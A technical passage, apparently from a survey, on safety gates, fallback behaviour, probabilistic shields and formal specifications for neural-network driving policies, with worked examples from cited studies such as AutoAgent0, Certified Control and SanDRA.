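The score could be a robustness percentage, measured in real time with the zero-failure test. The checker would run the network on 59 noisy copies of the current input and accept the action only if the network chooses it for every copy. At the speeds Wu and colleagues measured for arcade games, this would take about 0.01 to 0.05 seconds.

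However, such a gate would often refuse good decisions. A decision that withstands 99.9 percent of the noise fails this test 5.7 percent of the time. At five decisions a second, that means a refusal about every 3.5 seconds. The version that allows two failures in 124 trials reduces this to about one refusal every 12 minutes.

Bad decisions could also be certified if the policy keeps proposing them. Suppose a lane change withstands just under 95 percent of the noise. If the policy proposes it five times a second and the scene hardly changes, the lane change will more likely than not pass the 59-trial test within three seconds.

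The systems in this section set thresholds on scores other than robustness percentages, such as the disagreement between several networks or a rule-based rating of the planned path. They still show what happens when a vehicle's decision fails a check.

### Refusing an action can also cause harm

Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second on a motorway brakes hard for no reason, with another car 30 metres behind it at the same speed. The second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, so the second car travels 45 metres before it starts to brake. Even if it then brakes equally hard, it hits the first car. A car that stops in a junction blocks crossing traffic, and one that never merges into a gap in traffic has to stop at the end of the slip road.

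In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) call a monitor "tolerant" if it intervenes only when the proposed action would be a safety risk, and "sensitive" if it prevents accidents across a wide range of typical conditions. Either property is easy to achieve alone. For example, a monitor that never lets the car move is perfectly sensitive. Jackson and colleagues also consider handing control to a human driver problematic, because people who supervise automation become less vigilant.

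The total risk of a gated decision has two parts:

P(harm) = P(accept) · P(harm | accepted) + P(refuse) · P(harm | fallback).

Suppose a gate rejects 1 percent of decisions, and harm follows 20 in a million accepted actions and 500 in a million fallbacks. The overall rate of harm is about 25 per million decisions. A stricter threshold might halve the rate for accepted actions but reject 4 percent of decisions. The overall rate would then rise to about 30 per million, even though accepted actions are safer on average.

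The fallback therefore needs its own evidence of safety, gathered from the scenes in which the gate rejects an action. Braking tests on a dry, empty road are weak evidence that braking is safe in fog with a lorry behind. Rejections will also be most common for close decisions, such as merging into a tight gap.

### Refusing when ten networks disagree

In an early experiment with a gate for driving decisions, Hoel, Wolff and Laine simulated a 16-metre truck and trailer on a three-lane, one-way highway with 25 cars (*Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, 2020). Once a second, the policy chose among ten actions, including combinations of mild acceleration or braking with lane changes, and one hard-braking action.

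The policy consisted of ten networks trained on different random selections of the same driving experience. Each network estimated the Q-value of every action. The uncertainty of an action was the standard deviation of its ten estimates divided by their mean. During training, this ratio settled at around 0.01 for the chosen actions, so Hoel and colleagues set the limit at 0.02. The truck took the action with the highest average Q-value among those whose uncertainty was below the limit. If there were none, it stayed in its lane and braked at 4 metres per second squared.

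In one test of the gate, in a situation that had not occurred in training, a car stood still 300 metres ahead of the truck and slower traffic blocked the next lane. The truck was travelling at 25 metres per second and could detect vehicles up to 200 metres away. Its networks still gave the highest value to keeping its speed, which would have caused a collision. But as soon as the stopped car came within range, the uncertainty exceeded the limit and the truck braked hard enough to stop in time. A standard single-network policy braked too late and crashed. The hard fallback was essential because stopping from this speed takes about 78 metres at the fallback's 4 metres per second squared, but more than 300 metres at 1, the strongest ordinary braking action.

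In another test, a slow vehicle blocked the truck's lane while a car approached from behind in the neighbouring lane at 55 metres per second. The networks rated changing lanes highest, but the uncertainty was above 0.025, so the gate rejected that action. Braking gently had an uncertainty of about 0.015, so the gate allowed it. The truck braked gently until the fast car had gone by, then changed lanes. It never needed the fallback because the gate could select the best remaining action.

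These tests show that the gate can prevent a crash, but not how often it would intervene needlessly, because Hoel and colleagues switched it off for their 100 routine test episodes. The fallback also ignores traffic behind the truck. Disagreement mainly indicates an unfamiliar situation, and ten networks trained in the same simulator can agree on the same mistake. The limit of 0.02 does not carry over to other policies, since adding a constant to every Q-value would change the ratio but not which action has the highest value. Hoel and colleagues expect a real vehicle would still need a separate safety layer underneath.

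### AutoAgent0 and its threshold

*AutoAgent0* combines a gate with a much more elaborate fallback. In its main tests, a driving network called SparseDriveV2 proposes up to 30 paths covering the next four seconds, and a rule-based verifier scores each one:

score = G · (5T + 5P + 2L)/12.

G is 0 if the path leads to a predicted collision within a few seconds or ends off the road. T is 1 if the path leaves enough time before a possible collision, and 0 if not. P measures progress on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means an average speed of at least 5 metres per second. L is 1 if the path ends near the middle of a lane, and 0 if not. The car follows the best path that scores at least 0.43.

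If no path passes verification, a vision-language model uses the camera images to select one of 15 manoeuvres, such as waiting, reversing or passing an obstacle in the next lane. The software generates several versions of the manoeuvre, and the same verifier checks them. If they all fail, the model receives the reasons and selects again, up to three attempts in total. If the third attempt also fails, the car brakes.

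The developers tested six thresholds in the CARLA simulator on 34 routes chosen to include 17 types of unusual situation. A timeout means the car had not finished the route after 180 simulated seconds, usually because it was standing still.

| Threshold | Collisions per route | Timeouts | Successful routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.176 | 4 | 70.6% |
| 0.40 | 0.118 | 2 | 85.3% |
| 0.43 | 0.059 | 2 | 88.2% |
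| 0.45 | 0.147 | 2 | 82.4% |
| 0.60 | 0.029 | 8 | 76.5% |
| 0.84 | 0.000 | 12 | 64.7% |

The strictest threshold prevents every collision but leaves more than a third of the routes unfinished. At thresholds of 0.60 and 0.84, the number of unsuccessful routes equals the number of timeouts, so a car that avoided collisions almost always got stuck on the harder routes instead.

The differences between neighbouring thresholds are much less reliable. If the car drove each route once, as it probably did since the rates are round numbers, there were six, four, two, five, one and zero collisions. Collisions rose from two at 0.43 to five at 0.45, but even if both thresholds were equally safe, seven collisions would split at least that unevenly about 45 percent of the time. The developers say only that the results support 0.43 on these routes, and they do not show that it is the best threshold elsewhere.

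Progress raises the score, so some refusals at the strict thresholds may have nothing to do with danger. A plan to wait for a pedestrian makes no progress (P = 0) and scores at most 7/12, or 0.583, so it can pass at a threshold of 0.43 but fails at 0.60. At 0.84, the verifier refuses an otherwise perfect plan to creep past an obstacle at 2 metres per second, because it scores only 0.75. An unsafe plan can also pass. A path with too short a time to collision with another vehicle can still score 0.583 and pass at 0.43. The developers prevent this for pedestrians with an extra rule that sets the score to zero.

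### The fallback changes the result as much as the gate

*AutoAgent0* tests the system on the full set of 200 routes, adding one part at a time. SparseDriveV2 alone had 0.445 collisions per route and succeeded on 63.4 percent of routes. Adding the verifier, with braking as the only fallback, cut collisions to 0.095 per route but also lowered the success rate to 60.0 percent. Better detection of road users and obstacles improved both figures, to 0.050 collisions per route and 74.0 percent. Adding the recovery manoeuvres raised the success rate to 83.4 percent, but collisions almost tripled to 0.145 per route, because moving around an obstacle is riskier than waiting behind it.

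Having more manoeuvres available does not help if the software chooses poorly among them. When it picked one at random, the success rate was 73.0 percent, slightly worse than with braking alone, and there were 0.210 collisions per route.

The developers also fitted six other monitors to SparseDriveV2 and compared them on 160 of the routes. The network alone had a success rate of 63.8 percent, and all six monitors lowered it. The rate fell to 55.6 percent with a monitor that requested braking whenever the car broke a safe-distance rule, and to 46.3 percent with one that slowed the car when the network seemed uncertain. With AutoAgent0, it was 83.8 percent. The comparison may be unfair to the other monitors because their corrections took effect only if they scored higher than the original plan on AutoAgent0's verifier. In one scene with animals crossing, a braking request was not applied because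 it did not outscore the original plan, and the car collided.

The simulator pauses while the vision-language model chooses a manoeuvre, which typically takes 4.7 seconds with the model used in the main tests. A real car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel about 65 metres in that time. The developers acknowledge that their results don't demonstrate protection during such a delay, and that a real vehicle would need a separate low-level safety control running throughout. The final braking fallback doesn't have to pass the verifier, so it has less assurance than the vehicle's ordinary actions.

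### Certified control: the controller has to supply evidence

A gate must account for what is around the car, but the software that detects this is usually too complex to verify. A simple monitor that treats every nearby lidar reflection as an obstacle will brake for snowflakes, while one that ignores scattered reflections may miss a motorcycle. Jackson and colleagues propose leaving the interpretation of sensor data to the main controller, which must submit a certificate containing each proposed action and a selection of sensor readings that show the action is safe. The sensor signs its readings digitally, so the controller can select readings but can't alter them.

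For example, to drive straight on, the controller removes the reflections it attributes to snow and submits the remaining lidar points. The monitor checks that every point is at least a stopping distance away, that the points span the lane, and that the gaps between them are small enough. Each point shows that the line from the sensor to that point is clear. An obstacle within the stopping distance that is wider and taller than the permitted gaps would block at least one of these lines, so there can't be one.

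The monitor has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller, and Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the code carries out these checks correctly. They tested it, without the digital signatures, on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The monitor let the car continue through the confetti. When they made the controller wrongly delete the cables from the data, the gap in the points was too large and the monitor did not let the car continue.

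If the certificate fails, the monitor blocks the action. A version that checks lane markings in camera images then sends a stop command, as it does if no certificate arrives for 0.8 seconds. The stop itself requires no certificate. In tests on recorded drives, this version rejected correct lane lines because the paint had faded or cars queuing at a traffic light hid the markings. A bug in the controller can also trigger a stop when the road is clear. Jackson and colleagues find this reasonable in general but admit that it becomes more problematic when the intervention itself is risky.

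### The TEACHING use case: the network makes only low-risk choices

A vehicle doesn't need a risky fallback for its neural network if the network never controls anything dangerous. *Safety and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Bacciu, Carta et al.) describes such a design from TEACHING, an EU-funded research project. A conventional automated driving system, assumed to be safe, drives the car. One network estimates the passenger's stress from signals such as heart rate, and another selects a driving style, such as relaxed or sport, to reduce that stress. Sport mode may be permitted only in certain areas, or only while the passenger is alert and calm enough to take over.

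This design uses a robustness figure to certify operating conditions rather than single decisions. Before release, engineers use recorded sensor sequences to calculate the largest disturbance at which the stress network still reaches a required accuracy. They can then certify particular city zones, road types or weather conditions. In a condition that is unknown or has failed certification, the car disables sport mode and keeps the safe driving styles. The car therefore always has a permitted action, and the passenger loses only some comfort.

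Bacciu and colleagues propose this approach but report no experiment. It avoids the problem of an unsafe fallback by assuming a safe driving system underneath, which is missing when the learned policy itself brakes and steers. The approach could still be useful for part of a driving policy, for instance if a network only proposes optional overtaking while conventional software handles following and stopping.

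### Probabilistic shields: comparing each action with the safest

A shield is a gate that uses a model of the surroundings to predict where each action may lead. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, use a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the actions available in each and the probability of every next state. For each action a, a program calculates v(a), the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state after a if all later actions are as safe as possible. With v* for the lowest such probability among the available actions, the shield allows a if

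δ · v(a) ≤ v*.

At δ = 1, only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. At δ = 0.5, the shield allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one. Because the rule is relative, at least one action always passes and the vehicle never needs a separate fallback. But the permitted risk also grows with the danger of the situation. At δ = 0.5, if the safest action leads to an accident 20 percent of the time, an action with a 40 percent risk also passes. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks even an action with a risk of one in a billion.

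*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an absolute limit instead. Its shield normally allows any action if the system can then stay safe for a set number of steps with a probability of at least 1 − θ. Setting θ to 0.05 gives a 95 percent threshold, but the threshold applies to the probability of staying safe, not to robustness to disturbances. If no action reaches the threshold, the shield allows only actions whose probability of staying safe is within a margin κ of the highest available.

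A third design, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes under the name probabilistic logic shield, doesn't refuse actions outright. It applies to policies that choose at random, and multiplies the probability of each action by the probability that the action is safe:

new π(a) = P(safe | a) · π(a) / Σₖ P(safe | k) · π(k).

An invented example shows how the three rules differ. In an ordinary scene, the risk is 1 percent for slowing down, 1.5 percent for keeping the lane and 6 percent for moving left. In a critical scene, the risks for the same actions are 20, 30 and 45 percent. The policy initially chooses each action a third of the time.

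| Rule | Ordinary scene | Critical scene |
|---|---|---|
| Relative, δ = 0.5 | Slow down or keep lane | Slow down or keep lane |
| Absolute, θ = 0.05, κ = 0.01 | Slow down or keep lane | Slow down only |
| Reweighting | Moves left 32% of the time | Moves left 27% of the time |

The absolute rule with a small margin seems best suited to a car because it leaves the policy some freedom in ordinary traffic and restricts it to the safest option in an emergency. Reweighting has little effect in either situation, and none if all actions are equally dangerous.

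Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game Pac-Man and on simulated warehouse robots. For driving, the thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) applied probabilistic shielding to automated valet parking in a realistic simulator and describes this as the first such implementation. The method aims to make measures such as emergency braking less intrusive, but it gives up an absolute guarantee. The probabilities are also only as accurate as the model behind them, so a shield with a wrong model of how pedestrians move can approve a dangerous action.

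Even with a perfect model, checking each action separately doesn't limit the total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) shows that the relative rule can allow several actions in a row that together exceed the limit. It also proves that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the total probability of failure and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a trip leads to one of two junctions with equal probability, each junction offers a safe action and one that always ends in a crash, and the limit is a 50 percent chance of crashing. A policy that takes the bad action at only one junction stays within the limit, but a policy that takes it at both always crashes. The shield's decision depends only on the junction that the car has reached. If it allows the bad action at both junctions, the total risk can exceed the limit, and if it blocks the action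 at either one, it changes a policy that met the limit.

Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that keep track of the actions already taken. One version assumes the worst case for everything the shield can't observe. It guarantees the limit, but in their experiments it allowed only the actions that a zero-risk shield would allow. Another version starts from recorded histories and gradually permits more actions without breaking the limit. It was considerably less restrictive but can need many recorded histories.

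## How does a threshold relate to a formal specification?

A threshold such as 95 percent becomes a requirement only when someone states exactly what it applies to. A formal specification states this in a language with exact meaning, so a program can check whether a system complies. The two-input network from the proof examples is small enough to show one requirement in four forms. Its inputs are the car's speed and the nearness of an obstacle, both scaled from 0 to 1, and it brakes in the scene (0.6, 0.4).

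### One requirement in four forms

In plain English, the requirement could be that the car must still brake when its sensor readings are slightly wrong. Nobody can test this without knowing how large an error counts as "slightly wrong."

A more exact form consists of an input set and a forbidden output set. The input set X contains every speed from 0.55 to 0.65 combined with every nearness from 0.35 to 0.45. The forbidden set Y contains every output that scores driving on at least as high as braking. Many verifiers accept such a pair in VNN-LIB, a shared language for neural network verification. Apart from an opening line with the version number, the requirement looks like this:

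```
(declare-network policy
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [2]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.55))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.65))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.35))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.45))
(assert (>= Y[1] Y[0]))
```

X[0] is the speed, X[1] the nearness, Y[0] the score for braking and Y[1] the score for driving on. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the solver's task as deciding whether any input makes all the assertions true at once. The query therefore describes the failure, and the good result is "unsatisfiable", which means that no input causes it.

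It is easy to swap the safe and unsafe outputs when writing a specification. The survey by Marzari and colleagues defines Y as the set of unsafe outputs, but in its example of a robot facing an obstacle, Y contains the outputs that score left or right above forward. A verifier that applied this specification literally would report a violation whenever the robot turned away from the obstacle.

The same requirement can also be a formula with "for every":

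for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ 0.05: π(x′) = brake.

This is true exactly when the VNN-LIB query is unsatisfiable. The probabilistic form replaces "for every" with a threshold and needs a distribution for the disturbance d, for example uniform noise of up to 0.05 on each reading:

P(π(x + d) = brake) ≥ 0.95.

VNN-LIB can't express a requirement that a certain percentage of scenes be robust, because its assertions contain only arithmetic, comparisons, "and" and "or". To show that 95 percent of scenes are robust, a tester has to write one query per scene and count the "unsatisfiable" results separately. The threshold then appears in the test plan but not in the formal specification.

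Version 2.0 of the language also fixes several faults that could undermine a certificate. Version 1.0 had no formal syntax, and solvers adopted incompatible variants. It also couldn't specify what kind of numbers the solver should assume. A car's computer rounds every result, while many solvers calculate with exact real numbers, so a proof may not hold for the network that runs in the car. In version 2.0, the word "real" in a query explicitly allows the solver to ignore rounding. A query can now also include two copies of one network, as global robustness requires, or two networks with the same structure but different weights. An engineer could use two such networks to check that a version compressed for the car's computer behaves like the original.

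### A logic with a 95 percent operator

*An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2020) describes a logic that includes probabilities. The formula ℙ_(0.95, 1] ψ means that the statement ψ holds with a probability greater than 0.95. A policy that satisfies ψ with a probability of exactly 0.95 would fail, so a threshold of "at least 95 percent" needs an interval that includes 0.95.

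In this logic, a formula is true or false of a particular dataset. A program can check a formula on a finite dataset by counting the cases, but it generally can't do this for the unlimited stream of scenes on real roads, so the tester has to draw a sample. The same formula can therefore be true of the test data but false of real roads. If a decision survives 98 of 100 disturbances, the 95 percent formula is true of those 100, but the earlier calculation showed that this doesn't establish it for the whole distribution. A complete specification has to state whether its claim is about the test data or the whole distribution.

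The logic also has an operator for conditional probability, which can express the requirement that, given a pedestrian near the kerb, the car brakes with a probability of at least 0.95. The calculation covers only scenes that meet the condition, so good results on open road can't offset failures near the kerb. Kawamoto offers no method for proving such formulas and doesn't cover reinforcement learning or behaviour over time.

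### What a percentage gives up

Replacing "for every disturbance" with "for 95 percent of disturbances" can change whether a specification is true. The small network brakes under every disturbance up to ε = 0.15. At ε = 0.16 with uniform noise, the nearness reading lies between 0.24 and 0.56, and the car drives on whenever the reading is below 0.25. Those readings cover 0.01 of a range of 0.32, so the car brakes under 96.9 percent of the disturbances. The 95 percent formula is therefore true at this ε, although the "for every" formula is false.

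All the failures are in one part of the permitted error range. If the sensor always reads 0.155 too low, the car drives on every time, although each reading is within the permitted error. A "for every" formula that holds for a set also holds for any part of it, but a 95 percent formula can fail completely in a part with a probability of 5 percent or less. A 95 percent certificate that covers day and night together therefore doesn't carry over to a vehicle that later drives only at night.

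Rules that each hold under every disturbance also hold together under every disturbance. But if two rules each hold under at least 95 percent of disturbances, they are only guaranteed to hold together under at least 90 percent, because they may fail under different disturbances. With 20 such rules, there may be no disturbance under which all of them hold.

One counterexample is enough to show that a policy violates a "for every" requirement. But a policy that meets a 95 percent requirement can still have many counterexamples, so an investigator who reconstructs a single wrong decision after a crash can't conclude from it that the vehicle violated the 95 percent requirement.

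### Temporal logic and its own use of "robustness"

The forms so far concern one decision at one moment. Temporal logic adds operators for behaviour over time, mainly G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) uses it to give exact meanings to driving actions that a language model suggests. Speeding up becomes G(a > 0.2), an acceleration above 0.2 metres per second squared throughout the planning period. Stopping becomes F G(standstill), so the car must come to a standstill at some point and then stay there.

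Signal temporal logic is a version for measured quantities such as distance and speed. Besides true or false, it gives each formula a number, which researchers in this field call its robustness. The number is a signed margin. Farahani, Majumdar and colleagues (2017), in *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints*, build it up from simple rules:

- For "always", take the lowest margin over the period.
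- For "eventually", take the highest.
- For "A and B", take the smaller of the two margins.
- For "not A", change the sign.

Suppose a car must always keep at least the safe distance, and its gap exceeds that distance by 4, 1.5 and 3 metres at three successive moments. The robustness of this run is the smallest of these margins, 1.5 metres. Because this value is a distance, it can't be meaningfully compared with a 95 percent threshold. If the car only had to reach the safe distance eventually, the robustness of the same run would be the largest margin, 4 metres.

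*Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Average Space Robustness* (2016) explains that the number estimates how far the signal could change before the formula switches between true and false. Here, errors of less than 1.5 metres in each of the three values would not change the result. This resembles a certified radius, but it applies to the path the car drove, not the input to its network, so a run with a large margin can still contain decisions that a tiny change in the camera image would have flipped.

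A run meets the specification if its margin is positive and violates it if its margin is negative. A margin of zero can mean either. When the gap exactly equals the safe distance, the rule "at least the safe distance" is met and the opposite rule, "less than the safe distance", is violated, yet both have a margin of zero.

The size of the margin also depends on the units when a formula combines different quantities. If a car has 3 metres of spare distance and is 2 metres per second below the speed limit, the combined margin is the smaller number, 2. With speed in kilometres per hour, the spare speed is 7.2 and the combined margin becomes 3. Changing the units doesn't change the sign, so only the sign is safe to use without agreeing on a scale.

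### Combining the margin with the threshold

Under random disturbances, each run has a different margin. A requirement can therefore use both numbers:

P(margin ≥ 0) ≥ τ.

With a threshold of τ = 0.95, at least 95 percent of runs must meet the temporal specification. Farahani and colleagues require a robustness margin strictly above zero, because a margin of exactly zero is ambiguous. They tested their controller on a building's heating and ventilation, not on a vehicle.

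This combined requirement still ignores how badly the remaining runs fail. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) makes this objection to probabilities of satisfaction in general. Two cars that each fail in 4 of 100 runs both pass at 95 percent, even if one comes 10 centimetres too close each time and the other 8 metres. An engineer can add a second condition, such as that the margin stay above −0.5 metres in 99.9 percent of runs. This would tolerate some small violations but almost no large ones.

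A vehicle can also use the margin while driving, if it allows for errors in its predictions. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a monitor that surrounds the predicted path with a region that has probability 1 − δ of containing the true path. The monitor then calculates the lowest margin in that region and triggers a safety override if it is negative. If the predicted values are again 4, 1.5 and 3 metres but each may be wrong by 2 metres, the lowest margin is −0.5 metres, so the monitor intervenes even though a violation is possible rather than certain.

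*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) applies the correction to the margin itself, by comparing predicted and actual margins in earlier runs. If 95 percent of the predictions were at most 1.2 metres too high, a predicted margin of 1.5 metres gives a lower bound of about 0.3 metres, before a further allowance for differences between the earlier runs and the current drive. Here the car could continue. Errors in individual distances often don't affect the minimum, so correcting the margin directly can be less cautious than correcting every point on the path.

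### Robust but wrong, correct but not robust

Local robustness concerns how a policy's decisions compare with each other, while correctness concerns how they compare with what the scene requires. A policy can have either property without the other. In a hypothetical scene, a pedestrian is crossing 40 metres ahead, and braking gently or hard is safe but keeping the current speed is not. A tester runs four policies under 1,000 disturbances. Without a disturbance, each policy chooses the first action in its row.

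| Policy | Decisions under 1,000 disturbances | Same action | Safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady and right | Gentle braking 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Steady and wrong | Keep speed 1,000 | 100% | 0% |
| Unsteady but safe | Gentle braking 520, hard braking 480 | 52% | 100% |
| Unsteady and unsafe | Gentle braking 520, keep speed 480 | 52% | 52% |

The policy that drives at the pedestrian would pass a 95 percent threshold on "same action", while one that always brakes would fail. The threshold also can't distinguish the two unsteady policies, although one of them fails to brake in almost half the cases.

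The unsteady but safe policy would still fail a test that compares each decision with a single correct label, because traffic situations often have several right answers.

The two measures can differ widely. In *SanDRA*, Lin and colleagues compared a language model's suggestions with what human drivers did in 800 scenes of recorded city traffic. Across action types, the model's first suggestion passed the safety check in 74 to 92 percent of scenes but matched the human's action in only 0 to 52 percent. The model often made a suggestion that passed the check but differed from the action of a driver who was presumably also safe. The check covered only about one second of driving, so the pass rates do not estimate how often the suggestions would end without a collision.

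### Requiring a safe action instead of the same action

The remedy is to define a set S(x) of safe actions for each scene x and require the decision to stay in that set:

P(π(x + d) ∈ S(x)) ≥ τ.

S(x) has to depend on the true scene, not on the disturbed reading x + d. Otherwise, a disturbance that hides the pedestrian from the sensors would also make it permissible to keep driving.

Switching from the same-action requirement to the safe-action requirement takes only a small change in VNN-LIB. Suppose Y[0], Y[1] and Y[2] are the scores for gentle braking, hard braking and keeping speed, and the policy normally brakes gently. It fails the same-action requirement if Y[1] or Y[2] is at least Y[0]. It fails the safe-action requirement only if Y[2] is at least both Y[0] and Y[1]. Every failure of the safe-action requirement is also a failure of the same-action requirement, so a proof that the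 policy always brakes gently also proves that it always brakes. The reverse doesn't hold, so more decisions can pass the safe-action requirement. If the scene has only one safe action and the policy normally chooses it, the two requirements are the same.

Targeted robustness, a simpler intermediate step, forbids one particular change of decision. Grese and Pasareanu, in *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, describe a network that classifies a driver's reaction time as slow, medium or fast. A verifier could prove that small disturbances never turn "fast" into "slow", while allowing "fast" to become "medium". For a car about to hand over control, turning "slow" into "fast" seems the more dangerous mistake, and the same method could rule it out.

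Safe-action sets that list the safe actions for each moment can't guarantee safety over a whole scenario. Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of a wide road and a car can safely pass on either side. A policy that alternates between left and right five times a second always chooses a safe action but drives straight into the obstacle. To prevent this, the specification has to constrain actions over time, for instance by requiring a car that starts to pass on the left to keep left until it is past the obstacle.

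### Where the safe actions come from

Traffic law is one source. A German rule requires drivers to keep enough distance to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. To make "enough" exact, Lin and colleagues use the formula

d_safe = v²/(2b) − v_ahead²/(2b_ahead) + v · t,

where v and v_ahead are the speeds of the two vehicles, b and b_ahead are their strongest braking rates, and t is the reaction time. The temporal formula then requires that, whenever another vehicle is ahead, the gap always exceed d_safe.

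The reaction time t is set to 0.4 seconds and the following car's braking rate b to 6 metres per second squared. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second and the one ahead can brake at 10 metres per second squared, the safe distance is 33.3 − 20 + 8 = 21.3 metres. A reaction time of one second would raise it to 33.3 metres. A gap of 25 metres therefore has a margin of 3.7 metres with the shorter reaction time and −8.3 metres with the longer one. Anyone can see and challenge such choices when the rule is written as a formula, but the formula doesn't settle them.

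Safe distance is a popular starting point for formal specifications. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) lists versions written as plain inequalities, versions written in temporal logic, and one that researchers proved correct with a theorem prover. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) observes that traffic rules mostly use the operator "always", because drivers must obey them at every moment. Its formulas describe disturbances, such as another car cutting in, and mostly use "eventually" and "until". A specification can combine the two kinds of formula, requiring a rule to hold whenever a certain kind of disturbance occurs.

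The best-known source of formal specifications outside the law is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), which introduced it, starts from the premise that absolute safety is impossible, since a car surrounded by vehicles in the middle lane of a motorway can't prevent one of them from hitting it. RSS instead formalises a duty of care, with assumptions about what other road users can reasonably do. It must also allow useful driving, because an extremely defensive car would confuse other drivers and block traffic.

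RSS defines a set of safe actions directly. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) summarises the rule: a car at a safe distance may accelerate or brake in any way its limits allow, but a car that is too close must carry out a prescribed manoeuvre, called the proper response, within a given reaction time. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) makes the same distinction between RSS-safe and RSS-dangerous situations, and the response to a dangerous situation acts either along the lane or sideways, depending on what caused the danger.

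Tying the threshold to a formal specification makes the robustness requirement strict only where a wrong decision matters. When the vehicle is far behind another car, its policy can switch between speeding up and slowing down under every disturbance and still pass. Inside the safe distance, the policy must choose the proper response, and even a small disturbance must not change that choice. The guarantee depends on assumptions about other vehicles. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), the proper response should avoid a collision as long as other vehicles behave within a prescribed range, but it can be harsh.

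The set of actions that satisfy several rules at once may be empty. In one of Lin and colleagues' test scenes, a car approached a junction at 7.7 metres per second, and GPT-4o, instructed to drive faster, ranked three actions. The checker ruled out the first two because they led to a collision with the predicted traffic. The third, slowing down in the same lane, avoided a collision but couldn't satisfy the traffic rules. The car was going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly, which another German rule forbids without a reason. The car therefore used its emergency plan and stopped. To handle such conflicts, a specification needs to rank its rules or state exceptions.

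The checker calculates a set that contains every position the car could reach while obeying the rules, plus some it couldn't. If this set is empty, the action is certainly impossible. If it isn't, a safe path probably exists, but the car still has to find one. The tests used recorded traffic and a simulator, not a real vehicle.

### A traffic-light rule on dashcam images

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, tested a rule of this kind on real camera images. Two networks process the same dashcam picture. One estimates whether it shows a red light and whether there is a car in front, and the other chooses between braking and accelerating. The specification has two parts:

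- If there is a red light or a car in front, brake.
- Accelerate exactly when not braking.

A program compiles these rules into a circuit of logical operations. It then replaces "and" with multiplication, "or" with addition and "not p" with 1 − p, so that the circuit calculates a probability from the networks' scores:

p = (1 − p_car) · (1 − p_red) · p_accelerate + p_brake.

Braking is always allowed, and accelerating is allowed only if there is neither a red light nor a car in front. The formula adds up the cases that obey these rules. With scores of 0.8 for a car in front, 0.6 for a red light, 0.3 for accelerating and 0.7 for braking, it gives 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.7 = 0.724, where 0.2 and 0.4 are the scores for no car in front and no red light.

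The calculation treats braking and accelerating as a single choice whose probabilities add up to one, which the second network's softmax ensures. The paper's general formula multiplies separate probabilities for each statement, and applying it literally to these four scores would give 0.497. The sensible figure is 0.724, but it combines confidence scores and does not measure how often the system obeys the rule.

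The circuit uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication, so Manginas and colleagues can attach it to the two networks and run an ordinary verifier on the whole system. The verifier calculates a lower bound on p for all images within ε of the original. A frame counts as robust if this bound is above 0.5.

The images came from 22 videos recorded from an automated vehicle. Manginas and colleagues took one frame every two seconds and kept only those in which the vehicle obeyed the rules, which left 3,143 frames of 240 by 320 pixels. They used 80 percent for training and the rest for testing. On the test frames, the object network was 97.2 percent accurate and the action network 96.3 percent.

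| ε | Size in brightness steps (of 255) | Frames proved robust | Meets a 95 percent threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.003 | 96.82% | Yes |
| 0.00005 | 0.013 | 92.68% | No |
| 0.0001 | 0.026 | 82.64% | No |
| 0.0005 | 0.13 | 6.21% | No |
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 0% | No |

Only the smallest disturbance size meets a 95 percent threshold. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, even the largest disturbance size is about a quarter of one brightness step. Ordinary digital images store only whole steps, so any change to such an image would exceed all of these sizes. The proofs therefore don't cover rain, glare or even ordinary sensor noise.

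The percentages are lower limits because the verifier used loose interval bounds. The drop from 82.64 to 6.21 percent may come more from the proof method than from the networks. At the smallest ε, however, the networks probably already broke the rule without any disturbance in most of the frames that lack a proof.

One threshold, a cut-off of 0.5, applies to the rule's probability p in a single frame and decides whether that frame counts as robust. A second threshold, 95 percent, applies to the share of frames that pass. Raising the cut-off to 0.95 would make the test for each frame much stricter, and the example with a probability of 0.724 would fail it.

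The 0.5 cut-off can also let clear violations through. Suppose the object network gives a red light a score of 0.9 and detects no car, while the action network gives accelerating 0.55 and braking 0.45. A red light has been detected and accelerating has the higher score, but p is 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.45 = 0.505, so the frame passes.

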